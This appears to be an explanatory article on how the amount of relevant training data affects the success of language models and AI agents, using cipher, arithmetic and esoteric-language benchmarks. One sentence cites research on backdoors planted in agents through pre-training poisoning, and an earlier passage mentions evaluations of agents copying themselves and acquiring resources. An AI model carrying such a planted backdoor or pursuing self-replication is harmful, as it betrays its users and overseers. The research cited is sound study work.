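# Training-data coverage and the performance of AI agents

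## What it means for a task to be well covered in training data

Training-data coverage is the amount of text in a language model's training data that shows how to do a given task or its steps. The idea matters mostly because of a rule of thumb that AI agents succeed at tasks whose steps people have documented widely online and fail at tasks that few people have written about. The rule is hard to test because "documented" has several meanings and the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data.

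An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as running code or editing files and reading the results. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), a set of machine-learning tasks for agents, describes this loop in three stages. The model takes its memory and the current files and produces a rationale and an action. The computer executes the action, which may change the files, and returns an observation. The agent then adds all of this to its memory and repeats the loop until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or actions. The software that gives the model its tools, files and feedback is called the harness, and two agents with the same model can perform very differently if only one harness lets the model run its own code. The usual score is a pass rate, the share of tasks (or, in studies that specify it, of individual tests) that a system passes.

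The model inside the loop is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training then uses chosen examples and tasks with rewards. Many of these tasks are in training environments, where the model practises and is scored automatically. The model's training data includes nothing published after a date called the training cutoff.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to undo the last commit in Git, a program that records versions of code, without losing the work in it. Pre-training text contains the answer in many wordings, because people have explained it in tutorials and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Now suppose she asks for a change, perhaps just as short, to a deployment tool that her company wrote for itself. The tool has no manual, its configuration format exists nowhere else, and the reason one setting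 must come before another is in an old email thread. Pre-training text covers only what the tool has in common with other software.

### Four meanings of "well documented"

A task is covered in the strongest sense when its exact solution is in the training data. An agent can then succeed by memorisation, reproducing a stored solution instead of working one out. This may not matter to a user, but it matters to a tester, because contamination, the presence of a test's problems or answers in the training data, makes the score a poor guide to performance on any other task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, issued a call for test tasks, *Bounty*, which it was still updating in early 2024. *Bounty* asked for tasks whose solutions nobody had posted publicly, and told contributors to turn off their ChatGPT history while developing tasks, in case their drafts ended up as training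 data. METR's guide for task developers adds that confirming that a current model has not memorised a task does not fully remove the worry. A later model may train on the answer, and a model that cannot recite a solution may still benefit from having trained on near copies of it.

Near copies, which are solutions to similar problems, are a weaker but probably more common kind of coverage. The agent can keep the outline of a published answer and change the names and values. This fails when the problems differ in a way that affects the solution, for example when every published answer assumes an older version of a library than the task uses.

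Sometimes the training data covers only a task's component steps. For example, nobody has published a change to a particular company's deployment tool, but people have published plenty about reading a file, parsing its contents and restarting a server. The agent has to choose the right steps and combine them. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a 2026 attempt to find out which properties of a task make it easy for agents, separates tasks that an agent can solve by rote execution of well-known approaches from those that require combining known approaches in less obvious ways. An approach counts as known only if its implementation steps are at least roughly known, not just its existence. The analysis found little signal for any of its factors, which its author attributes mostly to the method and the dataset. The author still guesses that high-level knowledge of an approach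 helps "a lot" and that knowing the implementation details helps more.

The thinnest coverage is a manual with no worked solutions, which gives the agent only the rules from which to derive a program. The manual need not be in the training data, since a harness can place it in the prompt. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) put documentation in the prompt for five programming languages with very little public code. One of them also wrote reference solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation, using an interpreter to check them. This suggests that a manual can be enough for a person, but not whether it is enough for a model. The internal tool in the example doesn't have even a manual until someone writes one.

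People who cite the rule of thumb rarely say which of these they mean, but the difference matters when a task combines familiar steps in a new way. Agents should often succeed at such a task if coverage of the individual steps is enough, but fail if they rely on memorised solutions.

### The rule in the agent evaluations of 2023

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Koba Sato and colleagues (2023) tested language-model agents of the time on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents finished only the easiest tasks. They recovered from some mistakes when the error message was informative, but they often misdiagnosed what had gone wrong. These findings concern difficulty and feedback, and citing them as the source of the rule about coverage would be a stretch.

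*MLAgentBench*, from the same year, makes the point more clearly. Huang and colleagues assembled 13 tasks and counted a run as a success if the agent beat the starter code's result by at least 10%. Their abstract, revised in 2024, contrasts success rates of 100% on "well-established older datasets" with rates as low as 0% on recent Kaggle data-science competitions that may have appeared after the model was trained. The best agent, built on Claude 3 Opus with tools for reading and editing files and running Python, averaged 37.5%. It succeeded in all eight runs on a well-known exercise in predicting house prices. Its success rates were between 0 and 25% on the recent competitions and on a research task that involves training a small language model.

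This is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. The recent Kaggle challenges opened between August 2022 and May 2023, and the best-performing model, Claude 3 Opus, was a version from the end of February 2024, so some or all of these "recent" tasks may predate its training cutoff. The older tasks were also deliberately easier, so age, familiarity and difficulty vary together. Huang and colleagues describe some of the older tasks as well studied and "easy to iterate on" and others as introductory competitions, whereas they picked the recent challenges to be more realistic.

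A year later, the rule had become a summary of what agents could do in general. *MLE-bench* (2024) tested agents on 75 Kaggle competitions. The best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness made for such competitions, earned a medal in 16.9% of them on average. The paper reports that agents scored well where well-known approaches sufficed, but struggled to debug problems and recover from missteps. These results describe agents from 2023 and 2024, and are weak evidence of how often an agent from late 2026 would fail at the same tasks.

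### Why nobody outside the laboratories can measure coverage

To test the rule properly, a researcher would measure how much of a model's training text is relevant to each task. Outside researchers cannot do this for the leading models, because the training data is not public. They instead use a proxy for coverage, a public count that should rise and fall with the amount of relevant training data, such as the number of repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Researchers use such counts to identify low-resource programming languages, which are in real use but have little public code and documentation, and esoteric languages, which were designed as curiosities and have almost no public code.

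The proxies give very different figures. Sharma and Chopra recorded 684,596 repositories for Python from GitHub's topic pages on 4 May 2026. ITPro's *AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training*, a news report on an experiment with the obscure language Idris, gives 24 million, about 35 times as many. This is partly because a topic page lists only repositories whose owners chose to add the tag. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge the undercount but argue that it is uniform across languages, so the ratios between them are still accurate.

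That last step is doubtful. Somebody who writes an interpreter for Brainfuck, an esoteric language with eight commands, has good reason to tag the project "brainfuck", since the language is the point of the project. Somebody with a Python script for renaming photographs may not bother with tags. If so, the tag counts understate how much rarer Brainfuck is than Python. The choice of count can change the estimated rarity by more than a factor of ten. The Brainfuck tag appears on 2,028 repositories, which makes it about 340 times rarer than Python by tags, while ITPro's figure of 2,000 repositories for Idris makes Idris 12,000 times rarer than Python. The ratios differ this much, even though the two languages have nearly the same number of repositories, because the Python counts come from different sources.

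Even an accurate count of a language's repositories would not show how long the programs are, how many are copies, or which ones a company filtered out before training. The count is also for a whole language, while the rule of thumb is about tasks. A language can have millions of repositories and still no public example of what a particular user needs.

Coverage in post-training is even harder to measure, because it leaves no public trace. A company can write or buy thousands of practice tasks in some area without any of them appearing on the web. Sharma and Chopra infer that esoteric languages get little practice of this kind because they have almost no commercial value. That is a sensible guess about incentives, but nobody outside the companies can check it. Sharma and Chopra concede that they cannot observe the training data, and that a fully causal claim would need a controlled intervention.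 They suggest inventing a miniature language with syntax as complex as that of the languages it stands in for, then varying how much of it a model's training data includes.

### What else well-documented tasks have in common

That kind of control is useful because coverage seldom varies alone. Common tasks may also be easier. Tutorials start with simple things, and when enough people run into the same difficulty, someone writes a library that removes it. METR warned its contributors that a task's difficulty changes if someone posts a solution to Stack Overflow or makes a library that solves it "with a single call". The library helps an agent even if the agent's training data contains no copy of the finished solution.

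Common tasks also tend to be better specified. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) tested agents on changes to large open-source projects and considered whether the written requests might depend on emails or chat messages that the agents could not read. METR judged that they did not, because developers on these projects talk in public and keep the projects highly structured and well documented. Tasks involving the company's deployment tool are less well specified. An agent that fails at one may have lacked training examples, or it may have lacked a fact in the email thread that a new human employee would also have needed.

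Heavily documented programming tasks often come with tests, which let an agent find its mistakes while it can still fix them. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt proposes a rival rule of thumb based on verification: agents do best at software-engineering tasks that are easy and inexpensive to verify and need little novel ideation. He tentatively put the 50% time horizon of publicly available models on such tasks, as of 1 March 2026, somewhere between a month and several years, meaning that they succeed half the time on tasks that take a human that much working time. "Little novel ideation" overlaps with coverage, since an idea that is already online is not novel. Ease of verification is distinct from coverage, so testing agents on an undocumented tool with a good test suite would help show which rule better predicts performance.

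Ease of checking also affects what models practise. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that if you can verify solutions to a task, you can build a training environment for it, so tasks that are easier to verify are easier to train models to do. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 post, gives a version of this as the standard explanation for why models are so much better at engineering than at open-ended research. The post expresses some doubt, suggesting that a task may look unverifiable partly because current models are bad at it. Either way, an observer could credit documentation on the web for success that came from heavy practice in post-training. METR has run into the same ambiguity. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, METR speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, than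 on its usual suite because the specifications are precise and checkable "and/or" because companies already train on similar tasks.

### How a few unfamiliar steps affect a long task

Coverage may matter more for agents than for a chatbot that answers one question, because an agent's errors compound. As a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, an agent has to complete a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and its success at each step is independent of the others. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If two of the steps are unfamiliar and it gets each of those right only 70% of the time, the probability falls by half, to 0.99¹⁸ × 0.70², or about 41%, even though the other 18 steps are as well covered as before.

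Independence is a strong assumption. If both unfamiliar steps depend on the same fact about the internal tool, an agent that gets one right will probably get the other right too. If the two steps always succeed or fail together, the overall success rate is 0.99¹⁸ × 0.70, or 58%.

Letting the agent repair its errors changes the result more. If it notices 80% of its errors and can retry each of those once, with the same chance of success as the first time, an unfamiliar step succeeds 87% of the time instead of 70%, and the whole task 73% of the time instead of 41%. But unfamiliarity may also make errors harder to notice, since an agent with no examples of correct output has less to compare its own against. If it notices only 20% of its errors on the two unfamiliar steps, and still 80% elsewhere, the whole task succeeds 53% of the time. A test suite or a clear error message can help the agent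 notice more of its errors on those steps without any additional training data. The second attempt also isn't always independent of the first, since an agent that misunderstands the tool's configuration format may make the same mistake twice.

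## Counting training text and testing rare versions of common tasks

The developers of several older models published their training data, so researchers can count the text that bears on a question and compare the count with how often the model answers correctly. The companies behind today's leading models have not published theirs. To test closed models, researchers have instead taken a familiar task and changed one detail, which leaves the procedure the same but makes the task much rarer in web text. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024 and scores single answers from models without tools, so it is better evidence about why coverage matters than about what an agent in late 2026 can do.

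### Counting the documents behind a fact

The simplest approach is to count the documents that contain a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for trivia questions. They picked out the main entity in each question and in its answer, then counted the training documents that mention both. For a question about the city where Dante was born, a document counts if it mentions Dante and Florence. Their largest collection of text was the Pile, 825 gigabytes from 22 mostly English sources. The count is rough, because some documents mention both names but contain nothing relevant to the question. When they checked 300 of the matching documents by hand, this was true of about 40%, while 33% had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant.

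Accuracy still rose steeply with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and over 55% when about 10,000 were. It had four sample questions in its prompt and no search tool. Counts for either entity on its own predicted accuracy much less well. Among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both entities, neither of these counts correlated with accuracy, so having many documents about Dante and many about Florence doesn't help much if very few connect the two.

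Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the background text in front of them, so this result mostly rules out that the rare questions were harder to read.

As a better check, the team retrained a model. They first trained one with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4) and trained the model again. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that used to have many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already failed most of those. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall.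 Comparing the two models on questions whose documents were kept would have shown how much of the fall came from the shorter training. Even so, this experiment changed the training data directly, which the other studies of counts and rare variants described here did not do.

The paper also reports rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the document counts in five collections, although different groups had assembled the collections in different ways. A fact that is rare in one large web corpus is probably rare in the others, which supports using a public corpus as a proxy for a closed one.

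Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, and neither figure is much of a guide to models built differently four years later. The problem seems to have persisted, though. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, describes persistent failures on low-frequency knowledge even though scaling has improved average performance.

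### Counting numbers in arithmetic

Nobody can work out Dante's birthplace by reasoning, so a model needs to have seen it in training. But a model that has learned to multiply should find 23 × 18 about as easy as 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and how often pairs of numbers appear within five words of each other. They then subtracted the model's accuracy on the least frequent 10% of numbers from its accuracy on the most frequent 10%.

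With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplications right. The gap between the frequent and rare groups was 77.6 percentage points, so it must have got more than three quarters right in the frequent group and fewer than a quarter in the rare one. For addition, it got 88.2% right overall, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times, so they are rare only relative to the frequent ones.

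Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the 77.6-point gap. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, which could explain a good part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, since the model's accuracy was more than 20 points higher on 24 than on 23.

The one clear exception is converting decades to years, which only takes adding a zero. With eight examples in the prompt, the model got 99.6% of these conversions right, with no gap. This is what you'd expect if frequency stops mattering once a model has a rule that works for every number. Razeghi and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing for this task.

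### The same procedure in a rarer version

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) varies the rarity of whole tasks instead of single numbers. Its main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A.

The message "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv" uses a shift of 2, so each letter moves back two places to decode it. Y becomes W, g becomes e and each n becomes l, so the first word is "Well". In the third word, v, j and g become t, h and e, and a wraps around to y, which gives "they". The full sentence is "Well, if they don't come, so be it." With a shift of 13, the same sentence is "Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg". The method is the same, but moving each letter back 13 places is slightly more work for a person.

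GPT-4 decoded the second message perfectly. For the first, it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." The difference is that a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2, because people on web forums use it to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 shifts, telling the model which one each message used and giving it an example. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in C4, and under 3% on every other shift. It scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3 but only 2% on a shift of 2, which is hard to explain by difficulty.

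The frequencies in C4 don't fully explain the results either. A shift of 13 is by far the most common there, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues note that those shifts mostly appear in texts that explain ciphers, while 13 appears in forum posts, and that GPT-4's training data may have a different mix of the two from C4. A page explaining a cipher may also teach a model more than a post written in it, a difference that a raw count of examples would miss.

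The other pairs of tasks had similar results. These are the scores of GPT-4 in its June 2023 version, which McCoy and colleagues asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning or tools:

| Task | Common version | Rare version | Score on common version | Score on rare version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Write in Pig Latin | Usual ending "-ay" | Invented ending "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
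| Form an acronym | First letters of words | Second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 7/5 x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | 80% | 32% |

Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which suggests that its difficulty with reverse alphabetical order didn't come simply from having to go backwards.

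A low score on a rare version could also mean that the model did not follow the unusual instruction. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One of their 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because seven plus five is twelve, or one nine and three left over. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It correctly named the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it could usually follow the instruction to use that base. Another task was to predict the output of programs in a variant of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 scored 24.8% on this task, against 73.5% for ordinary Python.

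Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the versions are equally difficult. Base 11, for instance, has one more digit to keep track of than base 10. However, GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. It also scored higher in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 has more digits. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so commonness fits the results better than difficulty does.

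Giving the model worked examples closed most of the gap. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and in base 8 a single example was enough to reach 97.3%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gap didn't disappear and that the gains were levelling off. That seems a bit pessimistic, since the gap shrank from about 60 points to under 12 without any further training. GPT-4 could do most of these sums, but not reliably when given only a description of the task.

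### Why a text predictor favours likely answers

McCoy and colleagues predicted these failures from what pre-training rewards, which is guessing the next word. Let x be the coded message and y a possible decoding. The model needs the y with the highest probability given x, and by Bayes' rule

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y).

P(y) is how likely y is as a piece of text, before anyone looks at the message. P(x | y) is how likely the coded message is if y is the right decoding. With a known shift, this second quantity should be 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so P(y) shouldn't matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly leaves some probability on wrong sentences. Comparing the right answer y with a wrong answer z gives

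P(y | x) / P(z | x) = [P(x | y) / P(x | z)] × [P(y) / P(z)].

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that what the model has learned about the cipher favours the right answer by 90 to 1. If the wrong answer is 10 times as likely as the right one to appear in text, the right answer is still favoured overall by 9 to 1. If it is 1,000 times as likely, the wrong answer is favoured by about 11 to 1.

GPT-4's mistakes often look like this. When decoding "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it replaced "Annathon" with "Annabeth", a much more familiar name, and "Copyright" with "Prophetic". With the shift fixed at 13, its accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on sentences made of shuffled, unlikely words. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words also fell, from 97% when the answer was a likely sentence to 53% when it wasn't.

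The formula also shows how the effects of rare tasks and rare answers combine. A rare task gives the model fewer examples to learn from, so its estimate of P(x | y) is worse and the first ratio is closer to 1. A rare answer lowers the second ratio. This suggests that the riskiest case for an agent is an unfamiliar tool that looks like a familiar one. If a company's configuration format differs from a popular format in one keyword, the popular keyword is the more likely text, and the agent has seen few examples that could correct it.

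McCoy and colleagues' argument is about the problem that the model has learned to solve. They don't claim that the model calculates these two quantities, and they deliberately leave out post-training, which could affect their conclusions.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small open models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters support every shift equally, so a model without preferences would spread its probability evenly, but none of the three did. Gemma 3 4B put much of its probability around a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively connect with the traditional Caesar cipher's shift of 3. The experiment tested preferences for shifts, not sentences, and these models are far smaller than the ones people use for serious agent work. Still,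 it shows that the habit isn't limited to the models of 2023.

### What reasoning models changed

The scores in the table are out of date. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. OpenAI had trained it with rewards to work through problems in a long hidden chain of thought. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions of the original task pairs. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

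The original scores were too close to perfect to show a gap between common and rare versions of a task, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tests harder. When they asked o1-preview to sort lists in which every word began with i, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When they asked it to decode less likely sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, although it did about equally well with both on ordinary sentences. The model was also still more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

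On ciphers and acronyms, o1-preview used far more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in its hidden reasoning for the rare version than for the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly identical. An agent could likewise finish an unfamiliar task but take longer, and its pass rate would not reflect this unless it ran out of time or budget.

Nobody seems to have published results from these tests for a model newer than o1-preview. Models from 2026 would almost certainly do as well on the original pairs, since a 2024 model already made almost no mistakes on them. It is unclear whether the gap on the harder versions has closed or has moved to even harder tasks.

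### Copying an answer and reusing a procedure

The results of Wu and colleagues don't really support the idea that the models of 2022 and 2023 were reciting stored answers. When adding four-digit numbers, GPT-4 also got 83.4% of sums right in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and the training data very likely contained the sums of only a small fraction of them. GPT-4 must have had some procedure for adding, though it didn't carry over well to another base.

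In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) estimated which documents in a sample of 2.5 billion pre-training tokens had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents for these problems often showed how to reach a solution, with a formula or code.

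This fits what Kandpal and colleagues found when they deleted documents. A model needs documents that contain a fact to learn it, but it can learn a method from any of the documents that demonstrate it and then apply it to problems that none of them mention. The evidence for a general rule is limited, though, because the mathematics was simple and an answer could have been in the part of the training data that Ruis and colleagues didn't sample.

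*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by counting phrases in the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models. It measures how closely the probabilities a model gives to its outputs follow the frequency of related phrases in that data. Larger models did better on all four kinds of task in the study, but they followed the training frequencies more closely only in factual question answering. In translation and mathematical reasoning, they produced more novel output.

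More recent work has trained models directly on procedures, using sequences that are generated by simple algorithms and contain no facts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that specific types of this data improve specific algorithmic skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on such abstract data benefited more from later training on language, code and mathematics, so training on a procedure can help a model with material that looks nothing like the procedural data.

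An agent may not need a published solution to a task if its training data has enough demonstrations of the methods involved. But a method can work on a surprisingly narrow range of tasks. In 2023, GPT-4 could decode text shifted by 1 or 3 letters but failed when the shift was 2, so having examples of very similar tasks did not guarantee success.

### From single answers to agents

The models in these tests couldn't look anything up or run a program, and only o1-preview, through its hidden reasoning, had a chance to correct a mistake. An agent can usually do all three, which would make the cipher much easier. GPT-4 decoded "eqog" as "cake", but encoding "cake" with a shift of 2 gives "ecmg", so the mistake is easy to detect. GPT-4 was also worse at encoding with rare shifts, so it might have got this check wrong too. An agent that can run Python can avoid both errors by writing a few lines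 of code that move each letter by n places, and the code works as well for a shift of 2 as for a shift of 13. In their 2024 paper, McCoy and colleagues suggest running Python code as a possible way round the problem.

Tools also change what a researcher should count. For a model that answers directly, the relevant text is examples of a shift of 2, but an agent with Python can draw on programs that decode any shift cipher. Such programs are far more common, and the agent only has to set the shift to 2. A researcher who relied on a count that predicted GPT-4's failures in 2023 would therefore badly underestimate an agent that can run code, even one built on GPT-4.

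Search has a similar effect on questions about facts. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right paragraph from Wikipedia in the prompt, the models did best, rather than worst, on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. In practice, an agent has to find the paragraph first. A standard search method that added its top three paragraphs to the prompt improved accuracy on both common and rare facts, and most of all on rare ones, although it was slightly worse at finding the right paragraphs for those. Search can't find a paragraph that nobody has written, such as one explaining a company's undocumented deployment tool.

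No published work yet seems to trace an agent's choice of tools or actions to particular training documents, the way Ruis and colleagues did for mathematics. One difficulty is how much training happens after pre-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studies harmful behaviour that an attacker plants in pre-training data, points out that such behaviour has to survive later training that teaches the model new action formats and new ways of interacting with its environment. Useful behaviour also has to survive this later training, which makes it hard to trace an agent's action back to a particular web page.

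## The same problems in languages almost nobody uses

McCoy and colleagues changed one detail of a cipher and kept the procedure the same. Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench similarly keeps the programming problem the same but changes the language to one that almost nobody uses. In early 2026, the best models solved every problem in Python and hardly any in the unfamiliar languages. A follow-up study in June gave one of those models files, a command line and an interpreter (the program that runs the code), and the model solved 319 of 320 problems. Its training data had presumably not changed, so the improvement shows how far tools can make up for thin coverage. Weaker agents with the same tools did much worse.

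### How the benchmark works

The 80 problems are short exercises, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. The easy ones include adding two integers and counting the vowels in a line of text. The hardest include the Josephus problem, which is to find who survives when people in a circle are eliminated at a fixed interval. Sharma and Chopra set the levels before they tested any model, by writing an algorithm for each problem and judging how much the algorithm had to combine.

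They posed all 80 problems in each of five languages. Brainfuck's eight commands move a pointer along a row of memory cells, change the cell under the pointer, and handle loops, input and output. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, some of which change the direction in which the interpreter reads. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that a program applies to other functions. A Shakespeare program reads like a play whose characters hold numbers and change them by flattering or insulting each other. In principle, all five languages can compute anything Python can.

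The models were GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting ("xhigh"), o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation for the language, and the models had no web access. Two of the five prompting strategies asked for a single answer, one from the documentation alone and the other with three solved examples added. The other three ran the program and let the model revise it up to five times. One gave the model the interpreter's output directly, one added comments from a second model acting as a critic, and one divided the work between a planner, a coder and a critic. A program counted as correct only if it produced exactly the expected output in all six tests.

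### Adding two numbers in Python and in Brainfuck

In Python, `a = a + b` adds b to a. Brainfuck can only add or subtract 1. If a is in the first memory cell, b is in the second and the pointer is on the first, the equivalent is `>[-<+>]<`, which works like this:

1. `>` moves the pointer right, to b.
2. `[` starts a loop that runs as long as b is not 0.
3. `-` subtracts 1 from b, `<` moves to a, `+` adds 1 to a, and `>` moves back to b.
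4. `]` returns to the start of the loop unless b has reached 0.
5. `<` moves the pointer back to a.

Starting from 5 and 7, the cells hold 6 and 6 after the first pass, and 12 and 0 after the seventh.

The benchmark's problem is harder than this, because the program also has to read the two numbers and print their sum. Python does this in one line, `print(sum(map(int, input().split())))`. Brainfuck reads and prints one character at a time, so it reads a 5 as 53, the code for the character "5", and has to print 12 as the codes 49 and 50. A cell can't hold a number above 255, but one of the tests is 999 + 1, and others use negative numbers. The natural solution is to keep each decimal digit in its own cell, carry from one cell to the next and keep track of the signs. Brainfuck's cells have no names, so the programmer has to remember what each one holds.

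### Scores without files or a command line

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 missed one in each. The best score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, or 9 problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 when it could see the interpreter's output. The best scores in the other languages were 5 problems in Brainfuck, 2 in Shakespeare, 1 in Unlambda and none in Whitespace. All of these solutions were to problems from the easiest level. Drawing eight answers per problem instead of one helped very little.

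The three solved examples also made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The scores they list show a smaller gain of a quarter of a point, from 26 to 31 correct programs out of 2,000. By contrast, 16 examples closed most of the gap in GPT-4's base-9 arithmetic in 2023.

Sharma and Chopra write that their examples don't reveal solutions to the test problems, but all the examples they list are among the 80 test problems. If the list is right, a model could have scored 3 out of 80 in any of the languages by copying. Yet no model solved anything in Whitespace, even with three working Whitespace programs supposedly in its prompt. Either the list is wrong or the models couldn't reproduce a program they had just been given, which would suggest that they had trouble producing the output as well as learning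 the language.

Examples may help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025) tested models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a terse relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the difference to Pyth's similarity to Python, since an example can show a model how to rewrite code it already knows how to write. That is plausible, but the two studies used different problems, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

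The revised version of the benchmark has a better comparison with Python than the early version. On an early version of the benchmark's website, Sharma and Chopra compared about 90% in Python with 3.8% in the esoteric languages. Their early abstract for the ICLR conference compared 0–11% in the esoteric languages with 85–95% on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of Python problems. Those sets contain different problems from the benchmark's, so part of the gap could have come from the problems rather than the languages. In the revision, Sharma and Chopra ruled this out by testing the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. They also lowered their estimate of how much scarcer training data is for the esoteric languages than for Python, from 5,000–100,000 times to 340–60,000 times.

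### Wrong programs and programs that do not parse

Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures by how far each program got. When it wrote Brainfuck or Befunge-98 from the documentation alone, 15–20% of its attempts didn't parse, so the interpreter never ran them. Another 35–60% ran but printed the wrong output. GPT-5.4 typically had the right algorithm in outline but moved the Brainfuck pointer one cell too far or sent the Befunge-98 interpreter in the wrong direction at a branch. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before they ran. The Shakespeare programs, for example, often gave lines to characters they hadn't introduced.

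Sharma and Chopra interpret this as two stages of scarcity. With a little training data, a model learns to write code that parses but not to express an algorithm in it, and with even less it doesn't learn the syntax. Their counts of tagged GitHub repositories don't quite fit this explanation. They put Befunge-98 in the better-covered group and Whitespace in the scarcer one, but Befunge-98 has 86 repositories and Whitespace has 125. Unlambda and Shakespeare, with 25 and 11, fit the pattern.

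When asked to write Whitespace programs, the models often wrapped their answer in formatting marks or began with a sentence of English, even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers could represent a correct program, and concluded that the models had seen too few Whitespace programs to write one. But chat models have hardly ever had to answer in invisible characters in any language, so they could fail at this even if they understood Whitespace well. Sharma and Chopra also write in one place that Whitespace ignores visible characters, but in another that the interpreter rejects them.

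### Whether scarcity explains the gap

If scarcity were the main cause, models should do better in Brainfuck, with 2,028 tagged repositories, than in Befunge-98, with 86. The best scores go the other way, 6.2% against 11.2%. The likely reason is that Befunge-98 is easier to use. It has commands for reading a whole number, adding and printing, so `&&+.@` reads two numbers, adds them, prints the sum and stops. (It also prints a space after the sum, which a strict test would reject.)

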